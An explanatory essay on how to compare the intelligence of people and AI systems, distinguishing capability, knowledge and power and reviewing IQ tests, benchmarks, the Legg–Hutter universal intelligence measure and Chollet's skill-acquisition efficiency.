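# Capability, knowledge or power: how to measure intelligence when comparing people and AI

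## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence has no standard definition, for people or for machines. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists. Many overlap, but some concern what a mind can do, some what it knows, and a few how well a person succeeds in the world. These differences matter when someone asks whether an AI system is more intelligent than a human being.

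A research mathematician, a quiz champion, a head of state and a large language model (an AI system that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text) would rank differently on different tests. On unfamiliar algebra problems, the mathematician and the model would probably take the top two places, in an order that depends on the problems. On ten thousand factual questions across many subjects, the model would probably come first and the quiz champion second, while the mathematician may do no better than the head of state. If the test were who could close a border next week, the head of state would come first and the model, which holds no office and owns nothing, would come last. These rankings don't contradict each other, but we can't say which of the four is most intelligent until we choose one ranking or give a reason for combining them.

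The algebra problems test *capability*, which is what a person or system can do when it tries, given stated tools, time and resources. Legg and Hutter's own definition of intelligence describes a capability, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any situation, task or problem in which an agent acts and receives results. Other writers care more about how fast someone learns a new ability than about how many they already have. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow, for example, called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity".

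*Knowledge* is information that a person or system holds and can use, and its breadth is the number of subjects it covers. V. A. C. Henmon, another early psychologist, defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." Knowledge is practical to measure because anyone with a list of questions and answers can test it.

*Power* is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about with the position, resources and authority it has. Hardly any scholars explicitly define intelligence as power. The psychologist Robert Sternberg comes closest with "successful intelligence", a person's skill in getting what he or she wants from life in a given society. But this is still a skill, and someone who simply inherits everything he wants has not demonstrated it. Power also differs from *influence*, the effect an agent actually has on other people and events. A model that millions of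 people consult has influence, but it lacks the power to close a border.

### Definition, evidence and test

Someone who connects intelligence with problem-solving, knowledge or power may mean that this is what intelligence is, or only that it is evidence of intelligence or that some test of it measures intelligence. People often switch between these claims.

Medicine distinguishes more clearly between a condition, the evidence for it and the test that measures that evidence. An infection is the growth of harmful microbes in the body. A raised white-cell count is evidence of infection, and the laboratory's blood count is a test that can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the patient is infected. Doctors trust the test because they know how infection raises the number of white cells and how the test counts them. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* uses this example and objects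 that psychology has no comparably detailed theory connecting a test score to what happens in a clever mind.

It is especially easy to slip from treating power as evidence of intelligence to treating it as part of what the word means. Someone who calls Stalin a genius because he came to rule the Soviet Union may be offering his rise as evidence of an able mind, a conclusion that further facts could overturn. Or they may simply use "genius" to mean a person who gets that far, in which case no further facts could change the conclusion. Success can also be badly misleading as evidence outside the group in which people are used to judging it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

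The psychologist Edwin Boring removed the distinction in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This definition is more reasonable than it sounds. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) compares it with the history of the thermometer, which instrument makers built before anyone knew exactly what temperature was. IQ tests are also somewhat trustworthy when given to people. Legg and Hutter report that they are among the most stable tests in psychology and predict academic performance well.

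*A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct* warns, however, that a test may predict success at school and work and still not measure intelligence as psychologists define it. The definition psychologists most widely agree on, quoted in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, describes a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. It states that "test-taking smarts" are not enough.

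### A program that passes IQ tests

An IQ score gives a person's standing relative to other people. Test makers fit the scores to a bell curve centered on 100, so a score of 130 means the person did much better than most of the comparison group. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that if the score simply is intelligence, an AI system that scores 130 is about as intelligent as a person who scores 130.

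A student project shows what is wrong with that. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes about 960 lines of code that looked for keywords in a question, guessed which of a few standard types it belonged to, and applied a ready-made rule. For a number series, the program checked whether the terms rose by a fixed amount, were multiplied by a fixed amount, followed the Fibonacci pattern, and so on. For word puzzles, it searched a word list. It could not handle pictures, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a point for each picture question with *n* options, the average result of guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a form it could read. Its scores on twelve tests averaged 96.27 and ranged from 59 to 112.5.

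*An Anthropomorphic Method for Number Sequence Problems* (Strannegård, Amirghasemi and Ulfsbäcker, 2013) describes Asolver, a more specialised program built to continue number sequences like those in IQ tests. It did better still, scoring above IQ 140 on that part of one test. Mathematica and Maple, commercial packages that can do far more mathematics than Asolver, scored below 100 on the same part.

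A person who scores 140 on a number-sequence test can usually also follow an argument, read a contract and learn a new card game, so nobody needs to check these abilities separately. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) identifies the hidden assumption behind this inference, which is that the person taking an IQ test is not just a collection of special-purpose routines for answering common IQ questions. This is true of every human but need not be true of a program, and when it isn't, a high score is very little evidence of what else the program can do.

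One response is to make the test harder to prepare for. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have experts devise a unique set of tests for IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, accept that such experts could find questions that the average person passes and the 2003 program fails. But they argue that questions chosen because machines fail them work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Such questions separate people from current machines, but somebody has to write new ones as machines improve. This is a good objection to choosing questions because machines fail them, but it has less force against a broad range of new question types that no programmer has seen, which would at least expose a program like Asolver.

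The pattern extends beyond simple hand-written programs. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a tiny neural network on puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and the abstract grids of a test called ARC-AGI. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI, higher than most large language models of the time, with less than 0.01% of their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Unlike the large models, it could not write an essay or debug a program.

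### The g factor, and fluid and crystallized intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's score on one kind of puzzle carries information about their other abilities. Psychologists call the common factor behind this tendency the *g factor*. Charles Spearman proposed it in the early twentieth century, and according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, his approach still dominates the field.

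In the simplest version, each test score is a mixture of *g* and something specific to that test. The weight of *g* in the mixture is the test's loading. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Researchers estimate the loadings by finding the values that best fit a table of observed correlations. They still disagree about whether *g* is a real thing in the brain or only a convenient summary of the table. Either way, *g* describes differences within a population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubt that machines form a population in the required sense.

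Psychologists also distinguish fluid from crystallized intelligence. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about new problems, which Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe as solving problems where already-acquired skills and knowledge don't help. They note that it is statistically nearly indistinguishable from *g*. *Crystallized intelligence* is the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. A vocabulary test mainly tests crystallized intelligence. Raven's matrices, where the test-taker picks the shape that continues a series, mainly test fluid intelligence. The knowledge measure is therefore close to crystallized intelligence, while capability depends on both kinds.

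The division is harder to apply to a language model. A problem that is new to almost everyone may closely resemble many in the model's training text, so a correct answer alone isn't enough to tell which kind of ability produced it.

### Capability and performance

*Performance* is what a person or system did on one occasion. Luck and circumstances affect it, so it can overstate or understate capability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives two examples: a student who cheats succeeds without the ability, and a student who panics fails despite having it.

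Cognitive scientists draw almost the same line between performance and "competence", meaning underlying knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) shows how much experiments can gain from this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when they only had to watch a puppet show, they stared longer at objects that floated without support. They had expected the objects to fall, and their poor control of their hands had hidden this knowledge. Removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, though. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that the ability was missing.

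*Just aware enough* (2026) sets out Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability for AI: a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. "Tries" is in quotation marks because it is not obvious what it means for a machine to try. In practice, testers can only set a system to work on the task and remove the obstacles they know of.

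Tests sometimes miss abilities that a system has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a system understands that another person can believe something false. A model that has only learned to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format but still show this understanding in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. Human volunteers also often get instructions and practice rounds that the model doesn't. A single pass or fail is therefore weak evidence of whether a system has an ability.

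### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

The phrase "given stated tools, time and resources" in the definition of capability matters a great deal for AI because these can vary widely for the same system.

An AI *model* is the trained network. A language model on its own receives text, returns text, and then stops. An *agent*, in the general sense, is anything that acts in an environment and receives results, so people are agents too. In AI the word usually means a model inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The harness passes the model a request, carries out the action the model proposes, such as running a program or opening a web page, shows it the result, and repeats. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines an agent as a pair (*m*, *h*), a model and a harness. The AI company Anthropic likewise says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating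 the two working together.

The difference can be large. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks on which the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, so the exact ratio is not reliable, but the model's measured capability still differed between harnesses. A mathematician with a library and a month is likewise more capable than the same mathematician in an exam hall, so a fair comparison with AI must specify the conditions the person works under.

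A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Benchmarks have the same problem as IQ tests. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes an extreme form, the "big switch", in which a system merely recognises which problem it has been given and returns a solution its programmers stored. Even without such tricks, a benchmark may lack *construct validity*, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark with "reasoning" in its title, for example, may not define reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that in one review more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of their subject or none at all.

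*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) proposes a check that any such test should pass. Scores on benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rise and fall together, and benchmarks meant to measure different things should be distinguishable. Failing the check doesn't always mean the benchmark is bad, since the concept being measured may cover several abilities that don't rise and fall together.

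### AGI and superintelligence

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Definitions otherwise conflict. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, but did not specify which tasks should count. Older proposals included physical chores, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but these dropped out of common definitions when robots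 kept struggling with them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". Companies and commentators who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived therefore did not all mean the same thing.

*Superintelligence* is a higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that no human can beat doesn't qualify, because it is far ahead in only one domain. The definition concerns only cognitive ability, so a superintelligence doesn't have to own anything, command anyone or have changed the world, although Bostrom argues that one could end up doing all three.

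### Why the choice of measure matters

Forecasts, company announcements and arguments about danger all rely on the word "smarter". Two forecasters could agree on every benchmark score of the next ten years and still give different dates for AI "smarter than any human", because one means breadth of knowledge and the other means success at any task a person can do. A company that calls its new model smarter may be basing the claim on a few benchmark results or an improved harness. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some official AI policies already refer to AGI, and that how governments apply them could depend on which definition they adopt.

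The ambiguity can hide a missing step in arguments about the danger of AI. One common argument is that AI will become smarter than people, and that the smarter party ends up in control. If "smarter" means more capable, the second claim is empirical and needs evidence about how an AI system would turn ability into money, authority or physical force, and about who might stop it. If "smarter" means more powerful, the second claim is true almost by definition, but the first already assumes most of the conclusion.

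## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is the best-known attempt at a definition that covers both people and machines. They reached it by looking for what ten definitions from psychologists had in common. W. F. Dearborn, for instance, called intelligence the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, described it in terms of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment.

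All of these describe someone dealing with a situation outside themselves. Words such as "profit" and "effectively" imply that the person is after something, though the psychologists don't specify what. "Learn" and "new" imply that the person doesn't fully know the situation in advance. This is why the definition refers to an agent, goals and a wide range of environments.

Other psychologists define intelligence by listing abilities, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out such a list because they wanted to judge a machine by how well it achieves goals. The listed abilities help people achieve goals, but a machine might succeed with abilities that people don't have, or even with a huge lookup table of ready answers.

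### Agent, environment and reward

In the formula, an agent, written π, is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, written μ, is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1.

Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the goal because they don't want to assume that every agent understands language. Similarly, a trainer can't tell a dog what she wants, but she can give it treats when it does the right thing. The agent always tries to collect reward, but one environment may reward winning at chess and another solving a puzzle.

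Their example is the Two Coins game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, so the best strategy is always to guess one.

Now suppose that each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads come up in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of rounds and one head in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, so always guessing one is now a poor plan. A player who keeps count will soon notice the bias, because ten rounds with these coins produce about 16 heads in 20 tosses, and fair coins produce that many less than 1% of the time.

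| Player | Fair coins | Biased coins | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 50% | 32% | 41% |
| Always guesses two heads | 25% | 64% | 44.5% |
| Notices any bias and adapts | 50% | 64% | 57% |

In either game alone, some player who never learns does as well as the player who adapts. The adaptive player scores higher only on average across both games. This is why the definition covers a wide range of environments, and why learning raises a player's score even though the definition doesn't mention it.

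The table leaves out the rounds that the third player spends learning about the coins. To count them, we need to decide how much early rewards matter compared with late ones. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 per round on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent is ahead 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second is ahead 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds.

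They solve this by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which makes the schedule of rewards part of each environment. The agent's score in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there. In the Two Coins game, the reward for a correct guess could start at 0.01 and shrink by 1% each round, which gives a perfect guesser a total of 1. With the biased coins, always guessing one head has a V of 0.32 and always guessing two heads has a V of 0.64. A player who guesses one for ten rounds and then switches to two gets about 0.61, so learning slowly lowers the score.

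### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter's "wide range" covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. An environment's weight depends on its complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

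Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits gets about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Simple environments count for more than complex ones in this measure, which can seem backwards because exams usually give hard questions the most marks. The reason for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four terms, but its fifth term is 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct because choosing the simpler rule is intelligent. An agent that prefers simple explanations will gain on average only if simple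 environments count for more.

An environment can also be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine a highly complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

### The player who survives by luck

Another of their examples shows that an intelligent choice can have a bad result. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, he gets the note. If he says no, the questioner keeps it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But in the 13th round, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot him if he says yes. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

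Legg and Hutter hold that "yes" is still the more intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. The formula gives the same result, but only because it averages performance over environments rather than scoring a single game. The sensible player does worse in the deadly game. But a program for that game needs extra instructions about the 13th round, which make it longer than the program for a game in which "yes" is always rewarded. The formula therefore gives the deadly game less weight, and the sensible player scores higher across all such games.

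Testing over many variations of a task also helps answer an objection in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which discusses the Stanford marshmallow experiment. Children in the experiment could get more marshmallows by waiting. A child who ended up with more may have foreseen this, or may have wanted the marshmallows at once and waited by mistake, and the final count would be the same. This is a fair criticism of judging anyone by one outcome. But a child who waits by accident would also wait in games where waiting loses, so enough variations would reveal the difference.

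### How different agents rank

An agent that acts at random scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers reprogrammed it. They rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

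A learner that remembers more of the past scores higher still, and one that looks ahead scores higher again. A playground slide illustrates the value of looking ahead. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down afterwards gives about sixteen times as much as resting, so an agent that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom.

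AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed earlier, ranks at the top. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it because its definition puts no limit on computation.

It is much less clear where people belong in this ranking. Legg and Hutter expected a human to do well in very simple environments, but didn't know how well a human would do in the rest. Much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so they thought some learning algorithms might outperform people.

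The result also depends on when the test begins. AIXI is a method of learning, whereas today's language models have already finished most of their learning by the time people use them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose team includes Legg and Hutter, says that AIXI should be compared with a model's design together with its training method, scored over its whole lifetime. Alternatively, one could give AIXI the same training data first. The same problem arises when testing people, because a newborn and the graduate they become are the same agent at different ages.

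### A score that nobody can calculate

The most obvious practical objection is that no computer can calculate K. To be sure you had found the shortest program, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which.

Legg and Hutter admit this and reply that a definition isn't a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, so people check for a large number of them. If mathematicians instead defined "random" as "passes these particular checks", someone could build a sequence that passed them all but still had an obvious pattern. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't provide a number for comparing a person with an AI system.

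*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates the score without calculating K. If you write a program by flipping a coin for each bit, each extra bit halves the chance of getting any particular program. Short programs therefore turn up more often, so the sampling itself supplies the weights. Legg and Veness generated programs in a tiny language with eight commands, threw out those that ran too long, and used the rest as environments. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

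They then tested a few learning algorithms, most of them on 10,000 programs each. With 100,000 rounds per program, the algorithms ranked in the order their designs would suggest, with an approximation of AIXI first. On shorter runs, that approximation ranked lower because it learned slowly.

This shows that the formula can rank simple algorithms sensibly, but it doesn't tell us much about people. Legg and Veness looked at some of the programs about thirty symbols long and couldn't understand many of the environments they produced. They also mention an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a basic learning algorithm in small artificial environments of a different kind. Legg and Veness suspect that the simple random patterns suited the algorithm. If so, a test like this leaves out most of what people are good at, such as using language, handling physical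 objects and dealing with other people.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a simpler measure, replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This can be calculated, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, which is what Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid.

### The choice of reference machine

They didn't entirely avoid it. The reference machine is in effect a programming language, and a program's length depends on the language. For example, in a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess program is one word long.

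Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine affects their measure. Switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. They expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machines were simple. But the fixed number can be large, and a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

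In the Two Coins game, the ranking of two fixed strategies depends on how the versions of the game are weighted. With equal weights, always guessing two heads beats always guessing one head, by 44.5% to 41%. If the version with fair coins counts double, always guessing one head wins by 44% to 38%. The player who adapts comes first under both weightings.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can make an agent that does nothing score as close to the maximum as you like. They designed machines that put nearly all the weight on one environment. In that environment, rewards arrive as usual as long as the agent behaves in a particular way, but stop forever the first time it does anything else. The required behaviour can be as simple as doing nothing.

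The trick also works in reverse, to give AIXI a low score. Suppose AIXI is built for one machine but scored using another. The second machine can be chosen to put most of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. AIXI then scores close to 0, while almost any agent that makes a different first move, however unintelligent, scores close to 1.

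Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. However stupid an agent is, some environment rewards it and punishes its rival. Looking for agents that meet this standard therefore can't replace weighting the environments.

The usual reply is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they can imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no solution. Legg and Veness offer some reassurance, since the first machine they tried gave sensible results and small changes to it left the results much the same, though they accept that this is only one data point.

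*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a deeper objection, to using Occam's razor at all. It supports measuring how well an agent decides across many environments, but rejects simplicity as the basis for weighting them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. They use the score only to explain what it would mean for one system to be more generally intelligent than another, and don't try to calculate it.

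The newest test in this tradition is openly based on human culture. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses a small language model as the reference machine, so "simple" means roughly "easy to put into words". The test-taker has to continue a sequence. One example begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". To measure difficulty, he looks for the hint with the lowest score that lets the small model continue the sequence. A hint's score is its length in bits, which is lower when its words are predictable, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs. Counting the steps turns K into Levin complexity, which a computer can calculate in principle.

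He gave 51 of these sequences to twelve language models. Success fell as difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79), and the models' scores correlated fairly well (+0.76) with an index of general AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate dropped below one in three at 190 bits. The hardest sequence was at 380 bits, so better models could still score higher.

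This is the most usable test derived from the formula so far, but it measures only part of what the definition covers. Hernández-Orallo notes that it contains only sequences and leans towards English and Western culture. The test-taker also never acts on anything, a criticism Legg and Hutter made of his original 1998 version.

Leike and Hutter's result rules out a single objective intelligence score for every agent. The informal definition still holds, because people who disagree about the exact weights can agree that a flexible learner is more intelligent than an agent that does nothing. But when two agents have very different strengths, as a person and a language model do, which one counts as more intelligent may depend on the weights.

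### Viruses, firms, markets and evolution

A definition this broad may include things that nobody would call intelligent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* makes this objection with biological examples: some viruses infect several host species, tardigrades (microscopic animals) survive freezing and high pressure, and small jumping spiders adapt their hunting movements to their prey.

These examples count more against the informal wording than against the formula, which varies the goal as well as the surroundings. A tardigrade survives almost anywhere, but it would do very badly at the Two Coins game, and its toughness doesn't come from choosing good actions. The spider does choose its actions, within limits, so it would get a little credit, which seems right for a measure that comes in degrees.

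Firms are a harder case. A firm takes in information, acts on it, and can take up new goals when customers pay for them. The formula doesn't require an agent to have a single brain, so a firm qualifies, and a good one would probably outscore any of its employees. Genewein and colleagues accept this kind of result. They allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies of an AI system working together, and they require it to outperform large groups of human experts. I find it hard to object, as long as anyone comparing an AI with humans says whether they mean one person or a whole organisation.

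Markets and evolution fit this definition less well. A market responds to shortages, but the goals belong to its buyers and sellers, and only an outside observer can assign one to the market as a whole. Evolution has produced eyes and wings without foresight, and breeders can steer it towards their own goals, so it deserves some credit as a search method. But it needs many generations of failures to find anything, and those failures lower its score under the formula.

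Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition assumes an agent, a boundary between it and its environment, and a goal. In their view, general intelligence begins before any of these is settled, when an agent is still forming and working out which problems to solve. Legg and Hutter answer similar objections about creativity and consciousness by arguing that any quality that affects performance will be measured in some environment. For example, an environment that rewards discoveries also rewards noticing a good question. But the formula doesn't measure whether a goal is worth having, because the environment has already fixed what earns reward.

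### Whether an agent needs goals of its own

A person may be able to achieve goals she doesn't have. A mathematician who has never wanted to play poker has never won at it, but it would be a mistake to rate her as less intelligent for that. It would also be a mistake to give the highest rating to a man whose only goal is to eat dinner, just because he achieves it every day.

The word "ability" in the definition accounts for the case of the mathematician, and the formula accounts for both cases. The formula sets the same goals for every agent, regardless of what the agent wanted beforehand. It also gives every agent the same possible actions within an environment, which is relevant to the objection that the definition really describes power.

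Legg and Hutter say that intelligence involves having an objective. Their reason, put most plainly in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), is that without an objective an agent's intelligence "would have no observable consequences". But this only shows that we would lack evidence of the intelligence. A person who wants nothing could still be brilliant.

Rewards can set an agent's goal only if the agent cares about them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* gives the example of a puzzle game in which an AI system tries only to get the highest score, while a person gives up some points to have more fun. The person's lower score partly reflects this different goal. Similarly, a child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait for more of them. Testers can reduce the problem by offering prizes that people want, but a fair comparison has to check that both the person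 and the AI were trying to score well.

Under this definition, an agent must be able to take up a goal and pursue it, but it doesn't need goals of its own. A language model that does nothing until someone types a request can meet that condition. Its intelligence depends on how well it handles requests and how many kinds it can handle.

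## Intelligence as efficient learning

Whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how we measure intelligence. An adult can read a map, split a bill and spot a bad argument, and few four-year-olds can do any of these, so the adult is far ahead if we measure how many goals each can achieve today. But the child has gone from knowing no words to holding a conversation in only four years of learning.

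Legg and Hutter raise this question and treat it as a matter of time scale. Someone who solves a difficult problem immediately may be relying on experience, while someone with unlimited time may solve it by trying one thing after another, which takes little intelligence. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. In their formula, though, slow learning lowers an agent's score only through the rewards it misses while it learns.

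François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much new skill a learner gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Skill is the result of this learning. By this definition, the child may be as intelligent as the adult, or more so, but we can't determine this by testing what each can already do.

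To compare how efficiently two learners learn, we would have to teach them both something new. In what psychologists call a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each one, and sees how much the person improves. Legg and Hutter point out that an ordinary test can underrate someone who learns well but had little schooling. Dynamic tests are still uncommon because they take a lot of the tester's time and leave more room for bias. They are also hard to make fair because one learner may have more relevant experience. An adult learning a new card game, for example, has probably played others.

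### How developers buy skill

Skill at chess, like a high IQ score, is good evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine. Chollet argues that this is because a person has to learn the game, while a machine's developers can program knowledge of the game into it or train it on virtually unlimited data.

One way to make a program score well on a test is to build in knowledge, as Sanghi and Dowe did when they gave their IQ-test program ready-made rules. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it.

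The other is to supply more data. A program might store situations from a video game along with the best move in each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. This program learns, and its developer can make it as skillful as she likes by generating more examples. But it never gets better at handling situations unlike those it has stored.

Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this program. His example was OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

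### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

To separate learning ability from bought skill, Chollet's formula uses four quantities.

The *scope* is the set of tasks the measure covers, with a value attached to skill at each. *Priors* are the part of a task's solution that the learner already has before training. *Experience* is the relevant information that training offers beyond what the learner has already absorbed. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly affects priors or experience, so knowing a lot about Roman history doesn't lower someone's score for learning to juggle.

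*Generalization difficulty* is how much the solution differs from the simplest rule that fits the training examples, after allowing for what the learner started with. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short rule, that only positive numbers are "true", fits both examples but fails on a new number, −0.1, which is also labeled "true". A learner that kept the examples and compared the new number with them would have answered correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. If the simplest rule from training also worked for every new case, the generalization difficulty would be zero.

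Leaving out some details, the formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full version also averages over the different courses of training a learner might receive. Courses that don't bring it to the required skill add nothing to its score, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.

In a hypothetical example, two learners reach the same skill at the same task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10 million. The shortest program that performs the task well is 1,000 bits long, and both learners start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2. For both, value times skill is 1 and generalization difficulty is 0.5.

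The fast learner gets 80 new bits from each of its 10 examples and absorbs them all. Its experience is 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow learner absorbs almost nothing from each example, so the same information is still new to it the next time. If its 10 million examples each contain an average of 8 bits that it hasn't yet absorbed, its experience is 80 million ÷ 1,000 = 80,000, and its score is about 0.000006. The fast learner scores about 80,000 times higher, although both would do equally well on a test of skill.

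The formula counts information rather than examples, so the ratio isn't the million you might expect from the number of examples. Seeing the other 9,999,990 examples wouldn't change the fast learner's score, because they contain no new information for it.

A system whose developers built in the entire solution scores zero. Its priors are 1 and its experience is 0, so the divisor is 1, the same as for the fast learner, but its generalization difficulty is zero because it has nothing left to generalize.

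Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which no computer can calculate in general. Chollet mainly wants it to guide research and doesn't present it as the one true definition. For practical comparisons, he recommends choosing tasks that both systems can learn, making sure the systems start with similar knowledge, and fixing a level of skill that both can reach. The more intelligent system is the one that reaches that level with less experience.

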